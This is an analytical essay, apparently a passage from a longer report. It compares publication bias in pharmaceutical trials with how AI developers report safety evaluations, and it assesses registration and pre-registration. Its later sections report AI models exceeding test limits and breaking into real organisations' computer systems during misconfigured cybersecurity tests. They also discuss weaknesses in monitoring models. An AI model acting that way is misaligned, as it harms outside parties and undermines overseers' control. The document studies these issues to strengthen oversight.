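The first row uses a slightly revised count of the older antidepressant trials. Accurate reporting rose in all three comparisons, but the later groups are small, and one more misleading article would have cut the last figure from 83% to 67%. The comparisons also overlap, because three of the four newer antidepressants also appear in the study by Zou and colleagues. All three comparisons cover only FDA-approved drugs, so we cannot tell from them whether companies now publish the trials of drugs they abandoned.

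Journals still overstated the benefit of the newer antidepressants by about a fifth, compared with a third for the older drugs. The average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files. The gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

In their list of trials, eight of the 15 unsuccessful ones had a number in a public register, and journals reported six of those eight accurately. Of the seven without a number, journals reported one accurately and never published the other six. We would expect this pattern if registration made failed trials harder to hide. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a decision about that one drug could account for most of the difference.

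The two registered trials that journals did not report accurately both tested desvenlafaxine. Neither trial had succeeded, but the only article about them pooled their results, used a different method from the one planned to handle patients who had dropped out, and reported a statistically significant result. Turner and colleagues pooled the trials again using the planned method and got an effect size of 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, which includes zero. The article did not state that each trial had failed separately until the fifth page of its results section.

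Other things had changed besides the new rules. The newer antidepressant trials were about three times as large as the older ones, which may have made them harder to ignore. Companies had also faced lawsuits over antidepressants, including New York's suit over Paxil. Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the rules.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

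Company-funded trials tend to report more favourable results than other trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 Cochrane review that combined 75 studies of this pattern, covering more than 8,000 trials. Company-funded trials were about 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked. For example, if half of other trials had favourable results, about 64% of company-funded trials would.

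The review found no sign that company trials were worse at randomising patients or keeping treatment assignments secret. But companies may test better drugs than other researchers do, or compare them with weaker treatments. Either would produce more favourable results without any hiding or misreporting.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this problem by comparing trials of the same pair of psychiatric drugs, or the same drug and a placebo, under different sponsors. Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor, which competed with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

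The difference could be large, as it was for paroxetine. In trials linked to the drug's maker or seller, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, an advantage of 2 points.

In Oostrom's study of 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a company's involvement made its drug's advantage look about 49% larger than average. Oostrom also found that companies chose more effective drugs and weaker comparators, so the Cochrane figure probably reflects those choices as well as any bias in reporting.

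The effect of sponsorship was smaller in later trials and in registered ones. Oostrom measured it in standard deviations, but these describe how much results vary between groups of patients, so the figures are not comparable with the effect sizes in the FDA studies:

| Published trials | Effect of sponsorship |
|---|---|
| All | 0.17 |
| Published up to 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
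| Not registered | 0.19 |
| Registered | 0.00 |

The fall after 2005, the year of the journal editors' rule, is statistically significant, but the comparison also reflects anything else that changed around that time. The zero for registered trials comes from only 12% of the sample, and the difference from unregistered trials narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The data are consistent with registration having almost no effect or removing the whole bias.

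If companies create the bias mainly by leaving failures unpublished, registration is a sensible remedy, because it exposes the missing trials. When Oostrom added 77 unpublished trials to the analysis, the effect of sponsorship fell by 20%. When Oostrom then assumed that there were three more unseen trials for every one in the data, with results like those of the 77, the reduction rose to about 90%. Publication bias therefore probably matters, but how much it matters depends heavily on a guess about unseen trials. Differences in trial length, dose and type of patient explained almost none of the effect, although this estimate was also imprecise.

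Company trials still report very favourable results. Among the most cited trials of 2019 to 2022, 303 were funded only by companies, and Siena and colleagues found that the results favoured the sponsor in 279 of them (92%). This does not show that registration has failed, because doctors tend to cite successful trials and companies try to invest in drugs that are likely to work.

### Dropping weak drugs, or manipulating results

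A high success rate can come from honest decisions about which drugs to keep testing. Suppose companies run phase 2 trials, which look for early signs of benefit, on 200 drugs, half of which work. A trial gives a significant result for 70% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that do not, so 75 of the 200 trials succeed, or 38%. The companies then run phase 3 trials, the larger tests that usually decide approval, on only those 75 drugs. At the same rates, about 49 of these trials succeed, so the success rate rises to 66% without anyone hiding or altering a result.

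Economists call it selective continuation when companies stop developing a drug that failed in phase 2. This saves patients from taking part in further trials of drugs that probably don't work, and it doesn't mislead doctors as long as the companies report the failed trials. Manipulation, by contrast, means changing the analysis or the outcome measured until a trial looks successful, or leaving out unfavourable results.

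Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani (2020) tried to separate the two using results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. They estimated how many phase 3 results should have been significant if companies had done nothing but drop weak drugs. Medical Xpress (2020) gives their figures:

| Sponsor | Expected share of significant phase 3 results | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 65% | 68% |
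| Small companies | 57% | 76% |

Selective continuation explains nearly all of the large companies' success rate but leaves 19 percentage points unexplained for small companies. Selective reporting may explain some of that gap, since small companies' phase 3 results became noticeably more common at the 5% threshold for significance. The gap may also reflect information about the drugs that the companies had but that was not in the register.

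The researchers found no spike of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. A spike would have suggested that people were adjusting their analyses until the results barely passed. Ottaviani credited registration for the lack of a spike. But every result in the study came from the register, so the study could not show what would have happened without registration.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, came closer to testing this. They compared 3,604 trials registered before they started with 1,206 registered late. In the late group, about 50% more primary results narrowly reached statistical significance than narrowly missed it. Trials registered on time showed no clear jump at the significance threshold. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, which makes sense if researchers have less reason to manipulate results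 that matter less.

Sponsors that register on time may be more honest. To allow for this, Decker and Ottaviani also compared trials by the same sponsor, and the difference remained. This is some of the best evidence that registration itself helps, although a sponsor may still take more care over some trials than others. Only 9.5% of the eligible trials in the register had posted an exact statistical result, so the sample consists of trials with unusually open reporting, and it would leave out any trial that a sponsor hid entirely.

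The evidence on registration is mixed. Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no evidence that the journals' registration requirement had reduced publication bias.

### Outcome switching in leading journals

Registration lets anyone compare a trial's planned outcomes with those in its published article, but someone still has to make the comparison. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

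Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the standard. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

The 87% figure overstates the problem, because a single undeclared secondary outcome was enough to count against a trial. The average trial had 12 planned secondary outcomes, and leaving one out may not change a doctor's view of a drug. It is more worrying that 13 of the trials (19%) left at least one planned primary outcome out of the article entirely. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the switches made treatments look better, but they cite an earlier review in which switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could check.

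For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a letter listing the discrepancies. The journals published 23:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish its letters, by which time many doctors would have read the original article. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results. Editors have limited space, and a long list of minor outcomes can obscure the important ones, but neither journal explained why an article could not include a sentence saying that the outcomes had changed.

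The editors of these journals had made registration hard to avoid by requiring it, but a decade later they were not reliably checking what they published against the register. Registration did make discrepancies much easier to find. Chan's team in Denmark had needed access to ethics committees' archives, whereas Goldacre's team used public documents and spent one to seven hours on each trial.

### Late and vague entries

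Even a careful editor can learn little from a poor register entry. In Decker and Ottaviani's sample, sponsors had registered a quarter of the trials after the start date, and a trial can even be registered after it has finished. The suspicious jump in results came mainly from trials registered after a delay of more than a tenth of the trial's length. For a year-long trial, that is about five weeks, so the 21-day grace period in American law is probably not the main problem.

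A sponsor can also register a trial on time but describe the outcome vaguely enough to choose among results later. Suppose an entry gives the primary outcome only as "change in depression". If the trial uses three depression scales, measures patients at two visits and has two ways of handling dropouts, the sponsor can choose among 12 results and still claim to have followed its plan. The desvenlafaxine article shows that how a trial handles dropouts can matter.

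The register does not require a full analysis plan at the start, and few entries contain one. Sponsors can edit an entry at any time, and the register shows the latest version first, so a hurried reader may not notice that the outcome has changed.

Economics provides some evidence that the amount of detail in a registration matters. Decker and Ottaviani summarise research which found that registration alone made no difference to signs of manipulation in economists' experiments, but that experiments with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer signs of it.

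### How much of the improvement is due to registration?

None of these studies randomly assigned trials to be registered or not. Doing so would be impractical, according to Decker and Ottaviani, and the authorities have enforced the law too weakly to create a natural experiment, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who must register.

The before-and-after comparisons also cannot separate the effects of the register, the editors' rule, the 2007 law and the stricter reporting standards that journals adopted soon after 2000. The Vioxx and Paxil scandals became public in the same years. A company that published a failed trial in 2010 may have been responding to any of these.

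It is fairly safe to conclude that companies now report failed trials of approved drugs more accurately than they did in the 1990s, because the studies using the FDA's files agree on this and the changes are large. Registration probably caused some of the improvement, since trials registered on time seem better reported than those registered late, even when the sponsor is the same. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it contributed. Registers and results databases probably also reinforce each other, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of either, even in a well-designed study.

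There is much less evidence about side effects. Turner's team compared only the benefits of the newer antidepressants, and Zou's team did not examine safety outcomes. Yet some of the worst omissions in the Vioxx and Paxil articles concerned heart attacks and suicidal behaviour. These studies therefore give doctors some reason to trust recent articles more about how well a drug works, but not about its dangers.

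## What AI developers must disclose about safety evaluations

Medical articles are still least trustworthy about side effects, and AI safety evaluations are entirely about harm. They test, for example, whether a model would break into a computer network or could help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers describe their evaluations in a system card, the report they publish with a model. How much readers can trust that report depends on how many results the developer had to choose from and what the developer must disclose by law.

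### How a safety evaluation is run

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. It first chooses which version of the model to test. The customer version normally has safeguards that block dangerous requests, so the developer has to switch them off to learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. It then chooses the tasks, perhaps 100 laboratory problems, and decides how to word the prompts, which tools the model may use (such as web search), how many attempts the model gets and who will mark the answers. Finally, it compares the score with a threshold for concern.

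Each of these choices can change the answer. Say the model solves 4% of the problems on a single attempt with its safeguards on and 10% with them off, and that every attempt at every problem has the same chance of success. The developer could also allow ten attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them works:

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 4% | 34% |
| Safeguards off | 10% | 65% |

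With a threshold of 20%, the model looks safe in the first column and dangerous in the second. All four figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only one cannot work out the others. Unlike a drug company, which gains by publishing its strongest result, an AI developer gains by publishing its weakest. The developer can also get a weak result without hiding anything, by giving the model poor prompts or too little time.

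A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how much the number of runs matters. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such behaviour.

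Developers have more choice in how they mark a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI turned a published set of multiple-choice laboratory questions into open-ended ones when it tested its o3 model. OpenAI had a good reason, which was to make the test harder and more realistic, but readers could no longer compare the score with other models' scores on the original questions. Some developers mark the answers with another AI model, which tends to give higher marks to models from its own family.

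A threshold guards against wishful interpretation only if the developer sets it before seeing the score. Even then, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists near the front that the company had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Most trialists who switched outcomes did not tell their readers as clearly.

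### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
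|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What developers report | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results | Much the same as in California | A detailed report on each model's risks, evaluations and safeguards |
| To whom | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases |
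| When | By the release of a new model | By the release of a new model | By the release of a new model, with short extensions |
| What they may redact | Trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety | Much the same as in California | Almost nothing in the AI Office's copy, but commercial and security details in the public summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
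| Must they list planned tests in advance? | No | No | No |
| Must they report every test run? | No | No | No |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds in advance, but it does not have to list the tests for a particular model. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

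A developer that redacts one of these documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing. But if a developer runs five tests and summarises only four, readers may see no sign of the omission. Leaving out the fifth test could be illegal, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, outsiders have no list of tests to check the summary against.

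Some information goes only to officials. Developers must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days, while New York will allow 72 hours. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have made developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests, but the governor's amendments replaced most of the bill with wording close to California's.

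A federal law could override both state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have overridden a large amount of state law.

The European code requires the most detail. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. Signatories must also set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. But the code doesn't require a log of every run, and the public may see little of what the AI Office receives.

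The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises this omission and notes that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators with so little time have to leave tests out and cannot easily repeat a surprising result.

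The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. The EU maximum is more than the $450 million needed in the earlier example to deter a drug company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. California's fine would do little to deter the developer, though a public finding that it had misled people about catastrophic risk might deter it.

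California can also fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A vaguer framework is harder to break, so the fine gives cautious developers a reason to keep theirs vague.

### What frameworks and system cards leave out

The frameworks are vague. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

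These percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights. The study measured what companies had written down rather than what they did, so a careful developer with a short framework would score badly. But a developer that had adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

STREAM is the most detailed standard for reporting the evaluations themselves. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. A system card earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The developer should state, among other things, which version it tested, which safeguards were on, how many runs it did and how uncertain the score is. McCaslin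 and colleagues present Vioxx as a warning of what can happen when a company obscures worrying safety data.

STREAM would expose many of the choices in the virus example, because a reader would learn that the 4% came from one attempt with the safeguards on. It does much less about missing tests, because it applies only to the evaluations that a system card describes, and a developer loses no points for leaving one out. The developer must disclose whether it set its thresholds before or after running the test, but it can still get full marks if it set them afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard measures the quality of reporting and should not be used to judge whether a model is safe.

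In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argued in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. Developers often release the questions from ordinary tests of general knowledge, so others can repeat the tests. But when developers report that outside testers found that a model gave no dangerous help with weapons, readers typically get a few paragraphs, without the testing procedure or the reason for the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues described the reproducibility of overall low-risk verdicts on models as "near zero".

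The ranking in this position paper reflects judgement more than a count of system cards. The paper cites one systematic measure, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and none adequately reported how much test questions overlapped with training data. A model that has already seen the questions may score well for that reason alone.

AI developers have a good reason to withhold some details, because the most consequential tests concern weapons and cyberattacks, and a full set of questions and answers could help an attacker. Drug companies have no equally good reason to withhold a count of heart attacks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as AISI, and publish that body's statement about them. Safety is a poor reason to omit a total score, the number of runs or the date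 on which the developer set the threshold, since these would rarely help an attacker.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. She admits that this is hard. Even METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI, which she helped investigate, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

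### The Leaderboard Illusion

To show that a developer picks favourable results to report, researchers need to know how many results it had, not just that its reporting was incomplete. They have found this number for a ranking of AI models by capability.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and developers advertise high rankings. The paper found that the site let some developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

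Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If luck in the voting typically moves a score up or down by 10 points, the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. The score of a rival that tested only one version isn't inflated in this way.

The site's operators replied that any developer could submit several versions and that they had openly described their policy on private testing. They also said that a published model keeps collecting new votes, so early luck fades. This is a good answer to the 20-point example, as long as enough new votes come in and the site does not let the old ones dominate. If the versions differ in quality, picking the best is also ordinary product development, provided that customers get that version. Meta's customers got a different version from the one that ranked near the top, and the operators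 said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was experimental.

Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited. But the operators did not deny that private testing took place, and they defended it. The study is about popularity with users and does not show that a developer has hidden a dangerous result. McCaslin and colleagues cite private testing as the kind of practice that might spread to safety testing, where developers would be tempted to publish the lowest score instead of the highest.

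### What METR's reviewers saw

Reviewers with access to a company's private material can check whether the public version gives a fair impression. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and Anthropic sent it a revised version, according to METR (2026). In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

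In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were much less impressed by its safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version also gave them a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring of its models than they would have formed from the public evidence.

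Anthropic therefore withheld evidence that made its monitoring look worse. Its motive is much less clear, because a detailed account of how monitoring fails could help a person or a model evade it. Anthropic also gave the internal report to outside critics and let them publish their conclusions, which Merck did not do with its count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Still, people who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view, and they still cannot see the examples.

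*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as its own employees. More access has not meant more published evidence. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Drug companies also argued that disclosure would help their rivals, but in AI, speeding up rivals might itself be dangerous.

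METR had negotiated the right to say whether redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, similarly states that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. Outsiders have to trust METR on this, but they know roughly how much they are missing.

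Such terms are not standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. It adds that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Readers therefore cannot tell whether most system cards are honest. A developer may omit the number of runs to conceal it, out of haste, or because it believes nobody would want to know, much as trial results can go unreported through neglect.

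### Unfavourable findings that developers published

Developers have also published findings that embarrassed them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work.

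That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set it had overlooked. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the whole sequence. The first announcement was incomplete, but the company corrected it within weeks, and nothing suggests that it knew of the fourth incident in July. The correction shows the value of outside review, since Anthropic might not have found the overlooked transcripts if it had not been gathering material for METR.

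In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on contractors' chats, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this on 14 August, about four months after the gap ended in April 2026.

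In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld, presuming it did not leave out the worst ones. Readers have no list of tests and incidents, so they cannot check this. They know even less about most other developers. Anthropic appears in so many of these cases partly because it publishes more than most of its rivals and gives more outsiders access. A competitor with a cleaner public record may simply have disclosed less.

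## Whether compulsory pre-registration would work for AI safety evaluations

Someone reading a system card usually cannot tell how many tests the developer ran, or whether it set its threshold before seeing the score. Pre-registration would reveal both, because the developer would file a dated plan for each test before running it. The rules in California, New York and the EU do not require this. Several researchers have proposed registers for AI, and two studies published in 2026 tried pre-registration on AI models.

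### What the proposals would require

The most detailed proposal, *PREP-Eval* by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a voluntary protocol. The paper compares AI developers' incentives to report good results with those that led drug companies to bury bad ones. Under the protocol, evaluators write down their goals, methods and planned analysis, and submit the plan to a repository that records the date. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a summary of the protocol, the last step is a report that explains any departures from the plan. Two of the ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, but the protocol has no legal force. Carro and colleagues expect it to be most useful to small and medium-sized teams.

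The blog post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* suggests a similar register for researchers, ideally linked to a journal that would publish their results whatever they found. Researchers could then avoid repeating ideas that had already failed. But the post concludes that the database is probably not worthwhile, partly because it would need so many researchers to take part. Participation is a problem for any voluntary register of safety tests, since developers have less reason to join the more they have to hide.

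Other proposals would make registration compulsory. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a list of the most capable models. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to register it, describe its size, training data and security, and share the results of any evaluations it had run. Governments could fine developers a percentage of their turnover and stop other businesses from using unregistered models. *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, by Samuel Hill, proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", where organisations would register new AI products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects. High-risk systems would have to meet safety thresholds before release.

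| Proposal | What goes in the register | Compulsory? | Must the developer run tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval | The plan for an evaluation | No | No |
| Database of safety experiments | The plan for an experiment | No | No |
| National model registries | A model, with the results of any tests | Yes | No |
| AI ClinicalTrials.gov | A product or major update, with an assessment of its effects | Yes | Yes |

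The two compulsory schemes register models or products, and the two voluntary ones register tests. With a register of models, a government would know which models exist and who is responsible for them. It would not know if a developer had run five tests and reported four, because the developer would list its tests only after seeing the results. The government could detect the omission only if developers had to register each test before running it.

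*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes what such an entry should contain. Before deciding whether to release a model, the developer would register the harms it was testing for, the lowest rate of harm the test should detect, how it would choose prompts, and what result would change its decision.

### Two trial runs

Pre-registration normally works because the data do not exist when researchers commit to a plan. If an AI model is already available, a researcher can privately try different wordings until one gives the desired answer, and then register that one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a solution in which researchers register their method and then apply it to the first suitable model released afterwards.

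The team used two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predated public chatbots, so AI had written none of them. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. A result counted as false if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

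Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 models, and registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible new model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false result on the last of the earlier models did not produce one on Grok 4.20. The team then tested five later models. Across all 20 models, a false result did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

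Luck may explain much of why 73% of the false results (32 of 44) disappeared on the next model. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs of diaries would choose the second day at least 53 times about 31% of the time. If every false result were a fluke of this kind, about 69% would disappear on a second run with fresh data. Switching to the new model may therefore have removed few false results beyond those that repeating the test would have removed. Either way, committing to a method and then running it again removed most of the false results.

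A safety evaluation applies to one model, so a developer cannot substitute the next model. But the developer could register the evaluation's prompts, marking rules and threshold before it finishes training the model, when it does not yet know which choices would make the model look safe.

The other study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), applied pre-registration to safety tests themselves. It examined how a model's measured safety changes when a developer puts it inside a scaffold, which is software that might split a task into parts or ask a second copy of the model to criticise an answer. Gringras registered his hypotheses, then tested six models with no scaffold and with three different ones. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, refusals and the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. After exclusions, he had 60,112 scored answers.

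Two of the scaffolds lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had registered in advance that he would treat a difference of less than 2 points as negligible, so he could not have chosen that margin to suit the result. The third scaffold, which splits questions into parts, lowered the score from 75.9% to 68.6%. Some of that drop may come from the measurement, because the scaffold usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the parts on.

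That led Gringras to compare multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models resisted agreeing with the user in 34% of the multiple-choice answers and 53% of the open-ended ones. He fixed the design beforehand but did not register it, and he labelled the follow-up exploratory. He also scored the two formats by different methods, so the gap is weak evidence of which format is right. But it shows that a developer could change a safety score substantially by choosing a format after seeing the results.

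His registered plan also contained a serious mistake: the questions he had chosen to test whether models agree too readily with users were actually factual questions about AI. He replaced them after he had begun collecting data and kept the old questions as a comparison. He lists nine points on which the study departed from the plan at some stage, including a different statistical method and a limit on answer length that he had set wrongly. A rule against any changes would have forced him to report a meaningless result as his main finding on that topic. A compulsory register should therefore allow amendments, as ClinicalTrials.gov does, but date them and keep the old version. If a company replaced its questions halfway through a test, readers would have good reason to ask what the first answers were.

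Both studies show that pre-registration is practical for automated tests. They provide less evidence about whether it would restrain a company, because these researchers chose to register and had no model to sell.

### How the two fields differ

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, finds that public registers, ethics committees and independent safety boards are normal in drug development but not standard in AI. The main differences for a register are:

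| | Drug trials in the United States | AI safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Unit registered | One trial | Nothing yet; the closest equivalent is one test of one model version |
| Trigger | The first patient enrols | None yet; it could be the first scored run |
| Main outcome | A health measurement named in advance | Usually a score, with a threshold the developer may set afterwards |
| Deadline for results | One year after the last patient's main measurement | The model's release |
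| Quality check | Government staff review each submission | None required; some developers invite outside reviewers |
| Gatekeeper | Journal editors and the FDA | No journal or approval body |
| Maximum penalty | About $10,000 a day | $1 million per violation in California; 3% of turnover or €15 million in the EU, whichever is higher |

A rule that developers must register safety evaluations before running them would be harder to enforce than the same rule for drug trials. A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret, because the trial needs hospitals, an ethics committee and hundreds of patients. An AI developer can run an automated test on its own computers in an afternoon, and nobody outside the company will know.

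A drug company that runs too small a trial may miss a real benefit and lose a product, whereas an AI developer that runs too small a safety test may miss a real danger and get the reassuring result it wanted. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 would draw a harmful answer from a model. A test with 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set, would have a 59% chance of finding no harmful answers. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a developer would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. An AI register should therefore make developers state in advance how small a danger their test could detect.

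### A registry entry for a biological test

Researchers have already registered and completed a demanding test of biological risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The registered primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

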